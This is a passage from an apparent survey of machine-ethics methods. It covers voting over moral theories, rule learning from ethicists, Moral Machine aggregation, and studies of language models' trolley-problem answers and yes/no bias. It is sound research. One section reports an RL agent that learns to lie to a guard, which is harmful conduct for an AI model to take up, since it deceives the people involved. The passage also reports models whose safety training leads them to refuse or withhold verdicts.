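| Doomsday | As in the classic version, or harm a large number of people | −300 for the last option | −10 for the last option |

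In a fourth environment, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him.

Maximising the expected score failed in the classic environment for the same reason that k has no fixed value. With equal credences and five people on the track, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent diverts it. Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological scores by ten, which left the deontological ranking of the options unchanged. Diverting the trolley then scores −5.5 and doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent does nothing.

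They therefore turned to Nash voting, in which a separate neural network represents each theory and learns to use a fixed budget of votes for or against acts. The program multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the act with the highest total. This stops the scale of a theory's scores from affecting the result. However, the number of people in danger also stopped mattering, because each network learned to put its whole budget on its favourite act. The theory with more credence always won, whether X was two or ten. In the double environment, the agent never took the compromise of diverting the trolley onto two people, apart from minor glitches. Making the agent face two trolley problems in a row, with the second unknown in advance, made it somewhat more sensitive to the number of people. Training was often unstable.

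Variance voting replaces strategic votes with standardised scores:

vote(i, a) = C(i) × (Q(i, a) − μ(i)) / σ(i)

Q is the score of an act and what follows from it, μ is the average score of the available acts, and σ measures how widely the scores spread, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the vote stays the same. The agent now responded to the number of people in danger and sometimes chose the compromise.

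But σ depends on which situations the agent meets in training, so the agent's choice can too. Ecoffet and Lehman drew X evenly from 1 to 10. If we simplify the classic environment to a single decision, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With equal credences and five people on the track, diverting the trolley gains 4/2.6, or about 1.5, on the utilitarian side and loses 1/0.5 = 2 on the deontological side, so the agent does nothing. If X had ranged only from 1 to 5, the utilitarian σ would be about 1.15 and the gain about 3.5, so the agent would divert the trolley.

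A related fault appeared in the doomsday environment. Making doomsday available often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although neither theory ever favours doomsday. In the simplified version, the extra option raises the utilitarian σ from 2.6 to about 140 but the deontological σ only from 0.5 to about 4.5, so utilitarianism loses most of its influence over the choice between the other two acts. Problems of this kind are hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system without chance or a dictator must sometimes choose an option that every voter thinks is worse than another, or let an irrelevant option change the result.

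In the guard environment, an agent trained with a standard learning method often lied to the guard and then didn't push the man. The lie is wrong under deontology, and without the push it saves nobody. The method calculated the utilitarian part's vote for the lie as if that part would also control the next step, but it was outvoted there. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed this error by training each part on the act that the combined agent would actually take next.

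The way a programmer lists the theories can change what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a voting rule that they avoided, in which each theory has a budget equal to its credence and its votes are the square root of what it spends. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the votes are 0.77 and 0.63, so the agent diverts the trolley. If the programmer splits deontology into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, they get 0.89 votes between them and the agent does nothing, even though both versions agree about this case.

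These experiments were small. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once, and for unstable variants they chose by eye the result that seemed to best represent the equilibrium. The failures still matter because most of them follow from the formulas.

### Later proposals

Kolker and colleagues replace credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties, so they don't need k. They also replace expected utility with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which judges a decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. An outcome gives reason to regret an act if it violates a theory and another act would have been less likely to violate that theory. The program chooses the act with the lowest probability of regret. If a company funds drug research with a 50% chance of saving lives and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a good risk. But if utilitarianism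 and deontology have equal rank in Footbridge, pushing and refraining are both certain to give reason for regret, so the two acts tie.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep credences but let them change with the situation and with the act. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another. How many lives the insulin will save depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot can't predict well. They therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

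They show that varying the credences from act to act can make the program choose an act that every theory ranks below another. Suppose throwing a switch scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, while refraining scores 8 and 1. Both credences start at 0.5, but the effects of throwing are hard to predict, so for that act the programmer lowers the credence in utilitarianism to 0.1 and raises the credence in deontology to 0.9. Throwing then scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and refraining scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so the program refrains even though throwing scores higher on both theories.

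Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. It looks like one in the switch example, where throwing loses only because the deontological scores happen to be smaller numbers. If the programmer multiplies them by ten, throwing scores 19 and refraining 9, so the verdict again depends on a scale that neither theory specifies.

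### Ranks instead of exchange rates

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system that needs far fewer numbers. The programmer lists the values at stake and sorts them into strata by importance. Each act gets 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it goes against and 0 for one it doesn't affect. In the additive version, the program adds up each act's scores in the top stratum and moves down to the next only if there is a tie.

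In Switch, if each of the six lives is a separate value in the same stratum, throwing the switch scores 5 − 1 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4. In Footbridge, the programmer can put the value of not using people in a higher stratum, where pushing loses no matter how many lives it would save. The programmer then doesn't have to decide how many lives a violation is worth, and can see which stratum determined the choice. Unlike Dennis and colleagues' aircraft, this method also doesn't require ranking every value against every other. But if "the five" is a single value and "the one" another, both acts in Switch score 0 and the program can't choose between them.

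The system loses information about how large or how likely a harm is. Badea also uses the case of Hal and his neighbour Carla's insulin. If both lives are in the top stratum and property is below them, taking the insulin and leaving it each score 1 − 1 = 0 for the lives. Property then decides, and Hal leaves the insulin. With Kolker and colleagues' probabilities, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits, while Hal and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying if he takes the insulin. Badea's default scores are the same for the 84% risk to Hal and the 25% risk to Carla.

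Badea allows finer scores and weights within a stratum, which would let Hal take the insulin, but then the programmer has to set exchange rates again. Between strata the opposite problem remains, since a higher stratum always overrides a lower one and the programmer can't set a threshold at which it stops doing so. Badea reports that the system could reproduce the results of several earlier programs once he chose a suitable way of adding up the scores. This is good evidence that the system is flexible, but because it can be adjusted to match programs with conflicting principles, it gives no reason to prefer any one of those principles.

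## Learning a principle from human verdicts

A programmer can collect people's verdicts on particular cases and have a program find a principle that fits them, instead of writing one by hand. Someone still has to decide which features of a case the program records, and that choice limits which principles it can find.

### Rules learned from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns rules through a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist gives each of two acts a whole number for every relevant duty, positive if the act satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it, and says which act is preferable. The program then subtracts the worse act's numbers from the better act's.

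In their main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Six cases give these differences:

| Case | Preferable act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
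| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver speeds badly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

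GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a rule under which every act is preferable to every other. Reversing the signs of the duty differences in a real case produces a counterexample, in which the worse act is preferred. The program raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule excludes all the counterexamples. If this also excludes one of the real cases, the program adds another clause to cover it.

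After the six cases, GenEth prefers an act if it meets at least one of these clauses:

1. It is better on staying in lane by at least 1.
2. It is better on preventing collisions by at least 1.
3. It is better on preventing harm by at least 1.
4. It is better on speed by at least 1, and no more than 1 worse on harm.
5. It is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

Clause 4 lets the car stop the reckless driver in case 5 but not the driver going to the hospital, because stopping the latter would be worse by 2 on harm. A reader can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it.

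The rule fails when lane-keeping conflicts with safety, a conflict that none of the six cases covers. Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would stay in the lane and hit him. Taking control is preferable by clause 1, and leaving her in control is preferable by clauses 2 and 3, so the rule ranks each act above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, and adding this one would reveal the contradiction.

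They chose rules over numerical weights partly because they had proved in earlier work that simple weights can't capture every relationship between duties. However, weights would be enough for these six cases, since the preferable act wins every time if lane and harm each have a weight of 2 and the other duties a weight of 1. Those weights would also leave the driver in control when she swerves around the pedestrian, as long as the difference in harm is at least as large as the difference in lane-keeping.

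GenEth can also detect when two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts. The numbers in case 1 imply that the car leaves its lane whoever is in control. If the ethicist had assumed that the automatic control would stay in the lane and brake in time, both acts would have had the same numbers as in case 2. The ethicist would then have to add a duty or use a wider range of numbers to explain why the verdicts differ.

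The same would happen with Switch and Footbridge if the only duty were to save lives and the ethicist preferred acting in Switch but refraining in Footbridge, since acting saves a net four lives in both cases. Adding either a duty not to use people as a means or a duty not to push people would remove the contradiction. GenEth would learn the same rule with either duty, except for the duty's name, but the two duties could lead to different verdicts on Loop.

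To test the learned rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions repeated cases used in training, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 responses, or 85%. The test is therefore better evidence that other ethicists accept the project's verdicts than that the rules work in new cases.

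Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use the same kind of learning for customer-service chatbots. A trainer enters answers and labels each one ethical or unethical. The first example is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and from it the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. The second is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. By the fourth, it has added a clause against spreading false beliefs.

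The fourth answer exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable. At that point the program has no clause against emotional exploitation, although Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach it that manipulating customers through fear or sadness is wrong. In a later review, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), they argue that rule learning suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules people can read. But with so few examples, a single label can determine whether the program learns a clause.

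### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest collection of verdicts comes from a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw 13 accidents and chose for each whether the car should stay on course or swerve.

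The accidents varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For example, the probability that visitors spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones, averaged over everything else that varied.

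The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weaker. Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

Countries differed more in their preferences. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters with similar preferences. The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. MIT News calls the third cluster southern. The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and long-standing cultural traits. Because of these differences, a car that followed the worldwide average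 would not match local preferences everywhere.

Awad and colleagues did not claim that governments should simply adopt the results. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already proposed banning any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data, the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warned that governments which give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills children in such a dilemma.

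### Weights for individuals and groups

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the website's data to estimate what each person values. They first broke the characters down into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as "female" and "doctor". Each respondent has a weight w for each feature. If f(s) is the number of characters with a given feature whom outcome s would save, then:

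u(s) = Σ w × f(s)

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

If swerving scores 2 more than staying, the model predicts a 0.88 probability that the respondent will choose to swerve. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

A visitor who completes one session answers only 13 questions, too few to estimate weights for 18 features reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that people's weights vary around the average of their group, such as a country. The program estimates the group's average, how widely its members differ, and which weights tend to go together. For instance, someone who values infants highly probably also values pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The program outputs a set of weights for each individual and one for the group.

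To test the model, Kim and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents, fitted the weights to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. Accuracy, which they plotted without stating percentages, rose steadily as they added respondents. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues' model was also more accurate than one that gave everyone the same weights. In another sample, of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to decide when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 0.5.

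In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used machine learning on the Moral Machine data to guide the step-by-step construction of a simpler model, aiming for predictions that are both accurate and explainable. Both projects explain what people choose but don't specify how a car should act when people's weights conflict.

### Having the learned models vote

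Noothigattu and colleagues turned individual preferences into a single decision. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) has four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine supplied about 18.3 million, from 1.3 million people.
2. Fit a set of weights β to each person's choices.
3. Average everyone's weights into one summary model.
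4. When a dilemma arises, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

In the second step, the probability that a person chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β · (x − z)). Here x and z are lists of the outcomes' features, and β is a list of weights. The program multiplies each difference between the features by its weight and adds up the results. Φ then turns the total into a probability using the normal distribution, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 1 gives 0.84.

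Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fourth step gives the same result as a vote. Different voting rules often produce different winners. For example, plurality counts only first places, while a Borda count gives points for every position. The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Outcome a swap-dominates outcome b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged.

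Suppose a swap-dominates b, but a voting rule chooses b and not a. Moving b up to just below a in the surplus rankings can't make b lose, and then moving a down to b's old position can't make a win. The result is the original set of rankings with a and b exchanged. Any rule that treats all outcomes alike must now choose a, which is a contradiction.

In the summary model, an outcome with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. The top outcome therefore wins or ties under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. With a Borda count, removing a losing outcome never changes the winner, so the program avoids the fault seen in Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday environment, where an option that no theory favoured changed the agent's choice.

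However, the theorem applies to the summary model, and the averaging in the third step can reverse a majority. Suppose two people score A higher than B by 1, and a third scores B higher than A by 3. The first two would each choose A with probability 0.84, and the third almost never would, so A would get about 56% of the vote. But the average difference is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, so the summary model chooses B. A large weight in this model means that a person's answers are very consistent, so one very consistent person can outweigh two less consistent people.

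Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often this matters by comparing the summary model's choice with a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only how much is lost by averaging, not whether the individual models are accurate, and people answered only about 14 questions each. In simulations with 30 answers per voter, the fitted models picked the winner under the simulated voters' true weights 84.3% of the time.

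*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theorem to other notions of dominance and finds that many familiar voting rules still agree. It leaves manipulation to future work, although people lying about their preferences or voting several times is a concern for a system trained on an open website.

### What the features leave out

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total and of each of 20 character types. They leave out whether the car stayed on course or swerved, although the website varied this. Their program therefore can't learn that killing people by swerving is worse than letting them die by staying on course, even if every respondent believes it.

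Like a program that only counts deaths, a model trained on human verdicts can't distinguish Switch from Footbridge if its encoding omits the differences between them, whatever weights it learns. More respondents wouldn't help, because their verdicts wouldn't add those differences to the encoding.

The models of Kim et al. and Noothigattu et al. both add up the weighted features, so if a cat has any positive weight, enough cats outweigh a person. This problem mostly didn't arise on the website because the groups differed by at most a few characters. A program that applied the weights to much larger groups would be extrapolating to choices nobody had made.

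Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using gender or profession to decide who lives is questionable, and that the data omit probabilities and degrees of harm. GenEth has an advantage here because an ethicist can add a duty during the dialogue, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine could only choose between the accidents shown to them.

### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to see whether this restriction affected the results. One group had to choose whom a car should kill, for example men or women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally.

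When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The equal-treatment option didn't include the word "kill", which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of lives over one that also considered age, gender and status.

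In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method can affect the answers but argue that Bigman and Gray's method also has problems. Rewording the questions reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of them. A harsher wording, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might reduce it further.

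They also published data from a page that visitors could open after their 13 choices. It had a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for species, number of lives, age or legal crossing. On social status, people's choices had favoured high-status characters, but their slider settings favoured equality.

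The two groups therefore agree that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment, but users' slider settings still favoured the young. Neither result settles the question, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, and Bigman and Gray asked about age alone, so respondents didn't have to weigh it against other factors.

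### From a majority choice to permissibility

A preference between two acts doesn't show whether either is permissible, even when it is measured perfectly. Respondents to the Moral Machine had to choose one of two outcomes. They would all choose to save the larger group if they thought both acts were permissible and slightly preferred saving more people, or if they thought both acts were wrong and killing fewer people was the lesser wrong. No program could infer from those answers whether either act is permissible. GenEth's cases have the same limitation, because they record only which act is preferable.

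Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting by arguing that philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, but society still has to program the machines. They think an approximation that people accept is better than one chosen by a few engineers. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. The vote applies only after every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law hasn't settled the matter. Awad and colleagues add that ethicists' solutions would be useless if the public rejected the cars.

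The argument that mistakes cancel out depends on the mistakes being independent and on people being right more often than wrong. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the right act, but about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Aggregating verdicts therefore amplifies a prejudice that most people share. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want racist cars, let alone that such cars would be permissible.

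A better argument for voting is that it makes a decision legitimate even if it doesn't make it correct, as with an election. But the voters should know what they are deciding and have some claim to decide it, and a popular website isn't enough to ensure that. Noothigattu and some of his colleagues came closer to meeting these conditions with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible deliveries, many answering up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

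Anderson and Anderson draw the opposite conclusion from moral disagreement, and argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That would rule out machine decisions in Loop and perhaps Switch. The restriction is also a problem when a car's brakes have already failed, since the car will hit somebody whether or not anyone has authorised it to choose.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which ethical or legal principles decide the cases they cover and the vote decides the rest. If the principle were double effect, people could vote on whether to throw the switch, because it permits both throwing it and leaving it alone, but not on whether to push the man off the bridge. Pushing would remain forbidden even if most people favoured it. Someone would again have to write the principle by hand.

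## Giving dilemmas to language models

A researcher can type the story of Switch into a language model and ask what to do, without encoding the facts, the causal rules or the principle. The model can answer because it has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. There are no clauses to inspect, so the researcher has to infer from many answers which features of the case the verdict depends on. The training text also contains discussions of the trolley problem, so the model may repeat a published answer instead of working one out from the story.

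### Forced choices in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 19 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, based on those on the Moral Machine website. They wrote 460 short cases in English, used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages, and listed the two groups of victims in both orders. Many models refuse to choose who dies, so the researchers ended each prompt with the start of an answer, "it should save", for the model to complete.

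They also removed any mention of swerving or staying on course, because the word "swerving" biased the answers. The results therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes killing from letting die. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting program has the same limitation.

Jin and colleagues summarised each model as six proportions: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. Let h be the list of human proportions and m the model's. Then:

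misalignment = √(Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²)

The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all versions of Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4o mini's choices differed most from people's, mainly because it tended to decide every case of a given kind the same way. For example, it always spared humans over pets.

A model scores well on this measure by reproducing human disagreement. Suppose that in every dilemma 80% of people would save the larger group. A model that always saves the larger group agrees with the majority every time, but differs from the human figure by 20 percentage points. A model that saves the larger group in a random 80% of cases gets a perfect score, even though it goes against the majority in the other 20%. The second model would simulate a population better, but the first would be better for following the majority's verdict.

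The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest to human preferences overall, had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It gave more weight to animals in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, while in the others it always saved the humans. Most models' scores depended little on how many people speak the language. Some of the variation may come from poor translations, although Jin and colleagues checked samples of the translations.

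They then tested two Llama models in 14 languages, using five wordings of each prompt. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five wordings gave the same answer. Random choices between two options would do so 37.5% of the time, so the answers weren't random, but in about a quarter of cases the answer to one wording didn't reliably predict the answer to another.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had already concluded from similar dilemmas that models such as GPT-4 shared people's main preferences but applied them less flexibly. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the presentation of the options had distorted such results. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers. Oh and Demberg argue that the earlier conclusions cannot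 be upheld.

Fitting weights to a model's answers can make an order bias look like a moral preference. If a model always picks the first option and the child always comes first, the fitted weights will show an absolute preference for children. Presenting every case in both orders removes this false preference, because the model then favours the child in only 50% of cases. But a model that evaluates age and gives it no weight would also score 50%, so the result doesn't show whether the model evaluated the victims at all.

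### Answering "no" to opposite questions

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. The preprint tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. In a second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A third study found the same biases in the models' answers to everyday conflicts adapted from an online forum.

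A model that answers "no" to "Should I throw the switch?" may be biased towards inaction or towards the word "no". Asking "Should I leave the switch alone?" distinguishes the two, because a model biased towards inaction should now answer "yes". A model that answers "no" again has rejected both options. A researcher who took these answers at face value would record a strict dilemma, but a bias towards "no" is enough to produce them.

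404 Media reports that Cheung and colleagues suspect companies introduce or amplify this bias when they fine-tune models to behave well as chatbots. The bias also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes and instead found a tendency to say "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Changing a neutral A/B question in English to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

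Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how wording can affect models' answers to Switch and Footbridge. He was checking a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that models trained to reason before answering are more utilitarian. Their prompt said that the model knows the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and required a yes or no, without describing the scenario. Himmelreich ran this prompt and three variants 100 times each on four OpenAI models, two of them reasoning models (o3-mini and o3).

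| Case and prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Switch, "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Switch, story described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Switch, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, original | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Footbridge, "No or Yes" | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Footbridge, story described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
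| Footbridge, "Is it morally permissible?" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

The figures are the percentages of "yes" answers. In the first row, 69% of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict, so its figure there is weak evidence that it rejects a sacrifice most people accept. When the prompt described the story, all its answers were "yes". Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice had triggered safety training, which hid the model's verdict.

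Himmelreich treats the four prompts as equivalent, but they aren't quite, because "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions. Someone can consistently think that an act is permissible but better not done. GPT-4o-mini's answers on Footbridge fit this distinction, but they deserve little trust, since on Switch the model said "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The distinction can't explain GPT-4o's change from 14% to 100%, because both of those prompts asked "Should I?".

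GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, 30% of its answers to the original Switch prompt were "yes". Nine days later only 14% were, although the model version and prompt were the same. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model. A verdict attributed to "GPT-4o" may therefore depend partly on software outside the model.

### Separating the judgement from the answer format

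The models in Himmelreich's tests were already old by 2026. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5, with different amounts of reasoning. Huang gave them 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million separate requests.

The basic method is to ask each question in two opposite forms. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses an act when endorsing it requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing it requires a "no". Then:

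z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance on the act and b its bias towards "yes". Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of throwing the switch?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose throwing the switch?" 10% of the time. Then p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.9, so z = 0.2 and b = −0.6. The value of z indicates slight support for throwing the switch, but a researcher who asked only one of these questions would have reported 30% or 90% support.

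When a language model answers "yes" to a yes/no question, it may be favouring the word itself, its position among the options, or the verdict it expresses. Huang varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. Further tests with neutral labels such as A and B separated the effect of the word from that of the verdict.

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.91, where −1 is the maximum. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a bias towards whichever option came last for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an overall bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A yes/no test can miss this bias because a bias against the word "yes" can cancel it. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one measurable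 bias, although in Opus 5 at maximum reasoning every component was small.

How much such a bias matters depends on how close the case is. Huang models the two probabilities as:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the bias, s is how gradually the answers change near a tie, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a model with a stance of 0 endorses the act 95% of the time in one form and 5% in the other. With a stance of 0.8, it endorses the act more than 99% of the time in both forms. A biased model can therefore look consistent in an evaluation made up of easy cases.

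This may be why Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that rewording had little effect. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs of stories. Madur also changed only the story and not the answer format, where Huang found the large biases. The models disagreed with one another on 21 of Madur's 100 scenarios, and their agreement on those was close to chance.

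Huang's results suggest that a researcher can recover a fairly stable stance from the models, but not from a single yes or no. When the models rated each act on a numerical scale instead, different versions of the question gave fairly similar results. When they stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the classifications correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87).

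### Attributing a principle to a model

A model that answers each case consistently may not be applying a principle. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models would throw the switch and six would refuse to push the man. It concludes that the models reproduced the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. However, double effect, a simple ban on pushing people and a remembered textbook answer would all produce this pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the models on at least Loop and Drop Man, preferably in unfamiliar settings so that they can't recognise the problem.

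Applying a principle also means ignoring what it treats as irrelevant. Under double effect, it doesn't matter what order the options come in or whether a given verdict is expressed as "yes" or "no". A model that reverses its verdict when these change is not applying the principle consistently, however often its answers match the principle's. Researchers can generate such changes automatically. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that add one mundane sentence to a dilemma, for example about the weather, or retell it in the first person.

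Models' stated principles are even less stable than their verdicts. Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its answer. Turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named theory in 9% to 19%. Each figure is based on only three answers per scenario, but the theory changed more often than the verdict in all five models.

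### Grading the reasons

Another approach examines the reasons a model writes down. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, collected answers to 640 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. A second model then sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight consequentialist (concerned with outcomes) and eight deontological (concerned with duties and rules). The score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

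| When the model gives its reasons | Score | Consequentialist share | Success at saving the larger group, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
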